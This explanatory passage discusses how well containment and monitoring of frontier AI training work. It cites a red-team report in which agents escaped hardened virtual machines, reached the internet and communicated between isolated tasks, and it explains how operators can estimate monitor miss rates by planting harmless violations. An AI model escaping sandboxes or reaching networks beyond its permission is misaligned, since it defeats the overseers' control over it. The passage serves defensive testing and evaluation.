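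OpenAI's 20% figure measures overhead. Its August plan does not give the share of real violations that the monitoring catches or the number of false alarms. Adopting a plan also does not mean that it works everywhere immediately. The DNS incident of 20 September came 33 days after OpenAI published the plan, and the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

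The most useful published test so far is OpenAI's attack on its own barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, reports that the company's red-teaming agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. This is good evidence that capable models can defeat even the recommended barriers when told to try, and it supports the advice to use several layers and keep testing them. It does not show how often a model would escape without such instructions.

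An operator can measure part of the effect on its own system by planting harmless violations, such as an attempt to contact its own test server at a random time, and recording whether and when the run stops. If the monitor catches all of 20 such attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a miss. A script can easily make that many, but the result applies only to the kinds of violation that the operator planted.
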